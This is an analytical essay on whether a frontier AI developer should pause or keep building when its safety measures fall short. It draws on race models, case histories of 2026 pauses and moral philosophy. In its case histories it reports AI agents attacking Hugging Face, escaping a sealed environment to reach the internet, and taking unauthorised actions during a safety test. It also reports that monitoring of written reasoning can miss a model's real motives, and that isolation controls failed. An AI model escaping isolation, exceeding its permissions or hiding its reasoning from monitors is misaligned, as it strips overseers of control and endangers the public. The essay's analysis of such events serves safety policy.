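In another case, only the first system matters. Suppose the developer finishes first half the time and has no influence on its rivals. The total risk if it proceeds is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 5%, or 3.5%, so proceeding is safer than stopping. The developer's system now replaces a more dangerous one, whereas in the earlier case it was an additional source of risk. With these figures, proceeding lowers the total risk if the developer finishes first more than one time in six.

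The danger may also depend on the least protected system, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If rivals succeed, the attacker uses theirs, and the developer's safer model adds no risk. The developer's model adds to the total risk only in the 10% of cases in which rivals fail, so it adds 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2 percentage points.

| How the dangers combine | Developer stops | Proceeds, rivals' risk stays at 5% | Proceeds, rivals' risk falls to 4% |
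|---|---|---|---|
| Each system is a separate danger | 4.5% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Attackers choose the least protected system | 4.5% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Only the first system matters, and the developer is first half the time | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Theft of weights, escapes during testing and sabotage inside a company fit the row for separate dangers. Each developer has its own security, test environments and models it only partly understands, so a second developer adds another chance for these failures to happen. Help with biological weapons is closer to the row about attackers, provided attackers can get access to any of the models and the models offer much the same help. A model that offers help the others can't is partly a separate danger.

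The row for the first system fits an AI so powerful that it, or whoever controls it, could prevent later systems from doing harm. It also fits an AI that could seize control before a second one existed. Developers have released many frontier models since 2023, and none has seized control or made its successors safe or unnecessary. The other two rows are a better guide for models like today's, and in those rows a developer can justify proceeding only if it has a real influence on its rivals.

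A developer with an acceptable-risk limit of 1% is in a shortfall in every row, because its own model carries a 2% risk. The adequacy standard, applied to absolute risk, would require it to stop even in the bottom row, where stopping raises the total risk from 3.5% to 4.5%. This result is the strongest support for Anthropic's complaint about its old policy, but the complaint depends on the claim that the developer's system would replace a worse one.

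### Small additions by several developers

Considering only the risk that each developer adds is less reassuring when every developer reasons this way. Suppose five developers each have a model with a 2% risk, and the risks are independent. Together they impose a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 7.8%. Each developer can correctly say that it adds only 1.8 percentage points to a risk that would be high without it. If adding 2 points counts as acceptably small, all five can justify going ahead, and the public bears the whole 9.6%.

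The result is worse when the risks overlap. Suppose all five models have the same weakness, and any one of them would be enough for a certain attack. The total risk is 2%, but each developer's marginal risk is zero because the attack would still be possible without its model. Removing the risk would require all five developers to stop.

A regulator could avoid both results by setting a limit on the industry's total risk and dividing it among developers. To keep the combined risk of five independent developers at 1%, it would have to limit each to about 0.2%. Each developer's limit would be absolute, even though the regulator derives it from the total. Without such a regulator, developers need some way to predict what the others will do, a problem that economists and philosophers have modeled.

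### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

An early and much-cited example is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.
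4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's choice of s, however careful the losers were. The model therefore fits the bottom row of the table, where only the first system matters.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

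The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting someone else win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

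s = µ/(en),

and if that comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When µ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting and teams can afford to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
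|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in every row here, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

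Halving the enmity between teams (e) lowers the risk of disaster wherever there was any. Information about teams' capabilities raises the risk, a result that "Racing to the Precipice" describes as surprising. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, while a strong team that sees a rival close behind must cut its own to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 gives none.

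The race model supports the argument against stopping less clearly than it might seem to. With µ = 2, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and 50% with four, because the remaining teams take more care when one drops out. However, all the teams in the model have the same attitude to disaster, whereas Anthropic's argument is about a developer that is more careful than the rest. If that developer leaves, the eventual winner may be less careful. The 10-point difference is a rough guide to how much the developer's extra care would have to lower the risk to make up for the haste its presence causes.

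Experimental evidence supports part of this account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. If they copy an opponent's caution as well as its carelessness, one careful player can make the other more careful. But participants risk little in an experiment, while a real developer answers to shareholders, staff and governments.

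### Models from 2025 and 2026

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers how fast companies develop AI. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

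A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The minimum reduction, in accumulated risk per month, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3% a month. A rule that bound all three companies equally would require only r, or 0.25%, because no company would lose its place in the race by delaying and the rule would reflect the whole danger, whereas a single company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

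Gan borrows a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are illustrative figures, not estimates. The results for the three companies are:

| | Time to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a halt, the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three almost to a halt | 69 months | 6% |

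In the model, one company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 18 percentage points, only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. That gap supports Anthropic's preference for collective action, but nothing in the model makes a lone pause counterproductive. The two rivals even slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%.

Most of the 18-point reduction comes from Gan's assumption that each company's research is a separate danger, contributing a third of the total risk when all three move at equal speed. About 14 of the points disappear because one company has nearly stopped. Gan also assumes that the companies are equally careful and that none makes the others safer by example. Two of Anthropic's premises are that rivals are less careful and that a developer at the frontier improves them. Gan's result shows what restraint does if both are false, but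 does not test whether they are.

Rivals may speed up when one company shows restraint. In Gan's model with three companies, they slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount. Competition in the model also intensifies as companies are added. Two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows.

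In Gan's model, each company picks one speed and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment and can see what the other does. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

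Whether two rival firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, both race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, only restraint is stable. Where restraint is stable, a firm with a lead advances a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It pauses even though it expects the rival to keep racing, because going further would endanger its own profits.

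Firms that care only about profits prefer pacing together along the threshold only when racing is very dangerous. Suppose that racing together at full speed raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Pacing then lowers their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, so by Fudenberg and Koh's condition they do better pacing than racing only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. A firm that also cared about the public's losses would accept restraint at a lower risk.

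Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that information about rivals makes restraint harder, but the teams in their older model choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. When firms can watch each other and respond, each can hold back without fear of being left behind for long. A model with such responses is closer to how frontier developers behave over months and years, although it fits a final sprint less well.

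Two other papers consider players who differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. The leading country may pause from a position of strength, but the one behind is tempted to cut corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap". If every system is equally dangerous and someone will certainly build one, the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, so it gives nobody a reason to hold back. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional motive to race, which is to save the world from its rival. Both players can believe this at once. In that paper the belief can have a sound basis, since players who invest different amounts in safety research face different risks.

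### How a frontier developer changes its rivals' speed

The table of combined risks is based on the assumption that rivals succeed 90% of the time whatever the developer does, which is doubtful if the developer is one of the leaders. Amodei concedes that being ahead makes the Race to the Top work better but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's approach makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he has a low opinion of Anthropic's standard. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

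The effect on the earlier figures can be large. If rivals had only a 60% chance of success without the developer's discoveries to copy and its products to compete with, stopping would leave a total risk of 3%. That is lower than the 3.5% from proceeding, even when only the first system matters. The two options carry equal risk when the rivals' chance of success without the developer is 70%. Competition can also make rivals more careless. If it raises their risk from 5% to 7%, the risk from proceeding becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 7%, or 4.5%, which removes the benefit of proceeding.

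*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that when one company cuts safety work to move faster, its competitors fall in the ranking and have a reason to cut theirs too. These cuts could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

Better safety methods can also encourage companies to move faster. In one of Gan's variations, safety research becomes 25% more productive at every company. If no company changed its pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by using more of their computing power for capabilities, so the chance falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the gain is lost. On these figures, the published techniques that Amodei counts in favour of Anthropic's approach would still reduce the risk, but by less than they seem to.

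### Who judges the rivals

A developer making this argument has to estimate how careful its rivals are, usually while knowing little about their unpublished work. It benefits from judging them not very careful, and it has a reason to understate its own marginal risk. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive in Anthropic's old competitor clause.

A modest error in these estimates can change the answer. The developer in the table estimates a 2% risk from its own model and 5% from its rivals', but suppose an impartial assessor would put both at 5%. If only the first system matters, proceeding then gives a total risk of 5%, compared with 4.5% from stopping. If each system is a separate danger, proceeding gives about 9.3%, assuming the rivals' risk stays at 5%. Each developer will proceed in the belief that it is the responsible one if they all make the same mistake in their own favor.

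A company that judges its rivals to be less careful may still be right. Some developers probably are more careful than others, and a company may have good evidence of it, such as a rival's published test results or a serious accident. But an outsider with access to several companies could compare them better. METR has used extensive private data to check Anthropic's account of its own risk. If evaluators like METR worked inside all the leading companies, as Amodei proposes, they could test a company's claim that its rivals are less careful before anyone relied on it.

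### How far ahead the developer is

A developer with a large lead can pause for a while without being overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh's set-up can be used to work out how long. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development, and the leader's model is three months of development beyond the safety threshold. Safety research then needs six months to catch up. If the nearest rival is six months behind, it draws level just as the leader's model becomes safe, so the pause has removed the danger and the leader's only lasting loss is its lead.

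If the rival is only two months behind, it catches up after two months, when the leading models are still two months beyond the threshold. The pause has reduced the danger and postponed any further increase, but the developer has lost its lead and must decide again whether to resume or to keep pausing and let the rival move ahead. The argument about ceding the frontier becomes serious at this point, though it was not a good reason to skip the first two months of the pause.

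The relevant lead also depends on which rivals the developer fears. Mowshowitz credits Amodei with accepting that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. An American company may be months ahead of Chinese developers but only weeks ahead of another American one. If it is worried about an authoritarian state, it can wait while an American competitor passes it. If the competitor is the worry, an agreement or a law could slow both companies, and Amodei argues that they could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial position or the country's lead. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic was already asking AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

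Until such an agreement exists, a developer with no lead has the strongest argument for continuing, and also the least influence to lose. It cannot raise its rivals' safety standards as much as a leader could, and rivals that are already level do not need its discoveries. If it is more careful than they are, staying in the race is most likely to lower the total risk if only the first system matters. If each system is a separate danger, the developer would have to show that its example makes the others much safer. Even if it were right about that, it might still be to blame for its own 2%.

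## What happened when developers held back

Frontier developers have held back several times. These cases are evidence about whether one company can stop alone and whether it loses its place at the frontier if it does. It matters which activity a company stopped, because one that withholds a release can keep training.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Claude model, 2022 | Release | Training and internal research | Most of a year |
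| Anthropic, Mythos models, 2026 | General access to the less guarded version | Access for approved organisations, and sales of a more guarded version | Still in force |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and much other research | Smaller training runs | Two weeks, longer for some work |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training of unreleased models | Sales of released models | Several weeks |
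| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for software developers | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Until a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Sales and other research | At least six weeks |

### A model withheld before ChatGPT

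Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The company explained in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023.

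Anthropic wrote that it had started to deploy Claude now that the gap between the model and the public state of the art was smaller. This condition concerns marginal risk, and OpenAI's progress met it without Anthropic first having to find a better safeguard.

Anthropic was able to withhold a model on its own, but its restraint delayed the arrival of capable public chatbots by months at most. It also gave up a head start in the consumer market to OpenAI. Anthropic kept training models throughout, and four years later its models are among the strongest on sale. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't,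 and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

### Restricted access to Mythos

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

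Filters and access limits are mitigations, so Anthropic has not stopped anything in the sense of the adequacy standard, though it gives up whatever other customers would have paid for the less guarded version. Its main rival, OpenAI, took a similar route. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's statement of 1 September, described stronger safeguards for the release of Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattack. OpenAI did not offer an unguarded model to win the customers Anthropic had turned away.

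The US government had already halted an earlier pair of these models against Anthropic's will. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because it showed similar capabilities. When a government treats similar models alike, it limits what a rival can gain from a halt, a protection that a company pausing voluntarily does not have.

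### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI's first halt came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume.

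On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, which gave it a second reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

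The conditions for resuming depended on the work. Ordinary research had to move to better isolated computers with expanded monitoring, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Before starting the largest run, the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

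Some of the monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning. In August, Fortune (2026) cited research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much money this took, but the expense of the extra 20% of computing for monitoring continues after a pause ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in an August interview quoted by Forkast that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

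The commercial damage is harder to find. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after it had slowed the release. By 11 September people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### Anthropic's pause in the same summer

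When OpenAI published its August account, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that this pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents from late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after those incidents, it was still under way or had only just ended when Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

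Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, adds that Anthropic suspended non-essential training.

Both companies therefore lost some training time in the same summer, so their pauses are a poor test of what happens when one developer stops alone. They also had similar reasons to be careful. Both had just had embarrassing accidents and were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the field. A company under less pressure might not have paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step,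 but that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough and serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an AI agent in one of OpenAI's sealed research environments gained limited access to the internet. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and halted their use of tools inside the company. ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running.

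OpenAI dates the halt from 20 September to 1 October. Many press reports place its start on 25 September, the day OpenAI announced it. Hours before the announcement, the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, so the reports linked the two. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026), but did not say how confident it had to be. It expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

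Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the affected one, although the affected run's training already penalised this kind of escape. It therefore lost 11 days and some or all of the value of the computing already used on that run.

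Rivals had no obligation to wait. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Eleven days is also too short for a competitor's advantage to become visible, because any benefit would appear in a model released months later, where it would be hard to separate from everything else that affected the model's development.

### The model that missed the bar

On 28 September, while training was still halted, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

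GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale during the delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company lost at least one product cycle to the delay but kept its existing sales.

Some evidence suggests that a rival gained when OpenAI held back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first. But leading developers often overtake each other when nobody has paused, and OpenAI released a newer model within the month. One such episode cannot show how much of Anthropic's lead came from OpenAI's caution and how much from Anthropic's own work.

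### Anthropic's November delay

Press accounts of Amodei's essay of 30 November differ on what Anthropic paused. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) referred to a paused release in the headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but described a pause in training in the article.

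In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off "the pretraining of our next model" from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Starting it late will probably delay the model's release too, which may explain the headlines, but the passage doesn't describe holding back a finished model.

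Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. According to Amodei, no incident caused the delay. Nolan reported that the company could extend the pause in January if it was dissatisfied with its progress. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers may slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week pause.

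Outsiders have little way to check how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could perhaps check this by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it uses its computers until January.

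Amodei also announced a waiting period before Anthropic uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will try 14. Staff can presumably keep working with older models during the wait, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new one is. If it would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses about 2.8 days of progress and a 75-day wait about 15. The wait gives Anthropic time to find out whether the new model is trustworthy before it influences its successor.

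Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to Nolan. If shareholders had expected the company to lose its place at the frontier, the price should have fallen. But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend, and the essay covered much besides the delay. Investors may also have welcomed a lower chance of an expensive accident, or assumed that OpenAI would be slow as well. The rise suggests little more than that a leading company can announce a six-week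 delay without alarming its shareholders.

### Known fixes or a true shortfall

Most of these pauses happened because the company had not yet installed measures it knew about, not because the best known measures were inadequate. Network isolation was already available to OpenAI's engineers in August, and Anthropic knew how to block internet traffic before its agents misused it. A developer that followed only the best-available standard would also have had to pause to install these measures, unless it could do so while work continued.

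Two decisions by OpenAI come closer to cases in which the known safety measures fell short. One is the hold on its largest training run in August, while it waited for evidence that the model would be aligned. OpenAI could not be sure that the smaller runs would provide that evidence. Nobody had shown that the mitigations were sufficient, and the company put the burden of proof on itself.

The other is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had finished the model and had presumably applied the alignment methods it considered ready, but still judged the model too likely to act without permission. If OpenAI's "bar" was a limit on risk, it followed the adequacy standard by withholding the model. The shortfall would have been brief, since GPT-6.2 was ready within weeks. OpenAI may also have already known the remedy in September and found it easier to apply to the next version.

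The September escape shows how the phrase "known fixes" can mislead. OpenAI had strengthened its isolation and monitoring in August and allowed some work to resume on that basis. Five weeks later, the monitoring worked quickly, but the isolation failed. A developer can believe it is making a routine repair when its best measures are inadequate, and may find out only after it resumes work.

None of these companies paused because it had concluded it did not know how to make a model safe. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, so that statement has not yet been tested.

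### Why weeks are weak evidence about years

A pause to install known measures has a foreseeable end, so staff can prepare for the restart and investors can estimate the loss, while customers keep using the existing models. When developers pause because the known measures are inadequate, nobody can predict when better ones will be discovered and work can resume.

A developer's losses from a pause also grow unevenly, so its early losses can be a very poor guide to its later ones. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and its rivals continue at full speed. After a six-week pause, it still leads by about seven weeks and may have lost almost no customers. After a three-year pause, its rivals are 33 months ahead, and few people would pay much for its old models. Many of its researchers would have left for companies that were still training new ones.

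The faster research moves, the more progress a developer gives up in each week of a pause. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If development speeds up fourfold, a developer that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it would have in a 24-week pause before. It would lose less by pausing only training, because agents could continue with other research, but a halt to all capability research would stop their work as well.

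Lifland (2026), who wants the field to slow down, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even a three-year pause, 26 times as long as the one Anthropic has announced, might be too short. The company's experience in January will show whether it can resume on its own terms after six weeks, but not whether it could survive a three-year pause.

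## Whether the expectation that others will build excuses the developer

A developer that can afford to pause for six weeks may refuse to pause for three years because it expects others to build the same thing in the meantime. Anthropic has long reasoned this way. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company wrote that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. As an excuse for proceeding in a shortfall, the argument goes:

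1. If this developer stops, others will build models that are at least as dangerous.
2. The public will therefore face the same danger whether it stops or not.
3. So its decision to build makes no difference to anyone's safety.
4. An act that makes no difference to anyone's safety does nobody wrong.
5. So the developer does no wrong by building.

The first three steps are factual, and whether they hold depends on how the developers' risks combine. The fourth is a moral claim. It would also excuse a thief who took a phone from a park bench, if he was sure the next passer-by would take it, and a gunman who shot a man whom someone else was about to kill.

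Developers often mean instead that someone *worse* would build the model. That contradicts the third step, because it implies that the developer's decision makes a difference for the better, so the two excuses need separate answers.

### A job in a weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post would otherwise go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

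If only outcomes count, George should clearly take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each person has for what he does himself, as opposed to what other people do. A morality that ignores this responsibility would require George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

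A frontier developer differs from George in several ways. George would be filling a single vacancy, so by accepting he keeps the keener chemist out. A developer that stays in the race keeps nobody out unless only the first system matters. Otherwise, it just adds to the number of developers doing the work. George also does good only by working less zealously than the other chemist would have, so a developer that works faster than its rivals gives up this reason for taking part. And a company has no conscience for the work to violate, though its employees do, so the case against the company has to rest on the danger it poses to people.

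In the long run, George's colleague was also wrong about the laboratory. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, so the work George was offered is now illegal almost everywhere. But the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, and still secretly built a huge weapons programme.

### Harm that several people do together

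Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his most famous example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody. But the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a person who contributes an unnoticeable part of a harm is responsible for that fraction of it.

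A small addition to a catastrophic risk can mean many expected deaths, even if it seems as negligible as a single bean. In the earlier example, a release raises the world's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 10.3%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the extra 0.3 percentage points amount to 24 million expected deaths.

Fractions help less when one act would be enough to cause the whole harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another and burned the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Courts normally ask whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's act. Under that test, neither fire-setter would be liable, and the owner would have nobody to sue. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable, and American law now generally treats each of two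 such acts as a cause.

The rule has limits that matter for AI. The Wisconsin judges said they would have excused the railway if the other fire had been natural or much larger, so a developer with a far more dangerous rival might claim a similar exception. The rule also applies only when both fires are already burning. A person who burns down a house today is liable even if an arsonist was planning to do it tomorrow, though the expected second fire may reduce the damages he owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a live wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the damages should reflect how little life he had left.

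Derek Parfit gave a moral version of the rule in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman leaves him worse off, since the other would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to say that nobody wronged him. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. In the earlier example of five developers whose models share a weakness, each adds nothing to the 2% risk. The smallest group that could have removed the risk is all five, so on Parfit's account none of them is excused because it made no difference.

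Frank Jackson disagreed, arguing in *Group Morality* (1987) that a group can act wrongly even when none of its members does. Everyone in a fast stream of traffic might be safer if they all slowed down, but a single driver who brakes may cause a crash. This is a good defence for a driver who would cause a crash, but many developers could slow down without making anyone less safe. The defence also doesn't excuse developers who campaign against rules that would slow all of them down.

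Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make. One of his cases is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome. His principle fits rival developers badly, because they have no common project and each would be glad to see the others fail, but it fits the staff of a single developer much better. Under this principle, an engineer who helps to train a model above the acceptable-risk limit shares accountability for the project even if the company could replace her within a week.

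In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to these employees. Many of them are in George's position, since someone less careful might take their place. If every careful person left and the company carried on, its models would probably become more dangerous. But resignations can also change what a company does. If Amodei is right that recruits' reasons for choosing Anthropic influence its rivals, employees' stated reasons for resigning should have some influence too. Resignations would also weaken a company's claim to be the careful one, because that claim depends on the people it employs.

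### Clean hands at other people's expense

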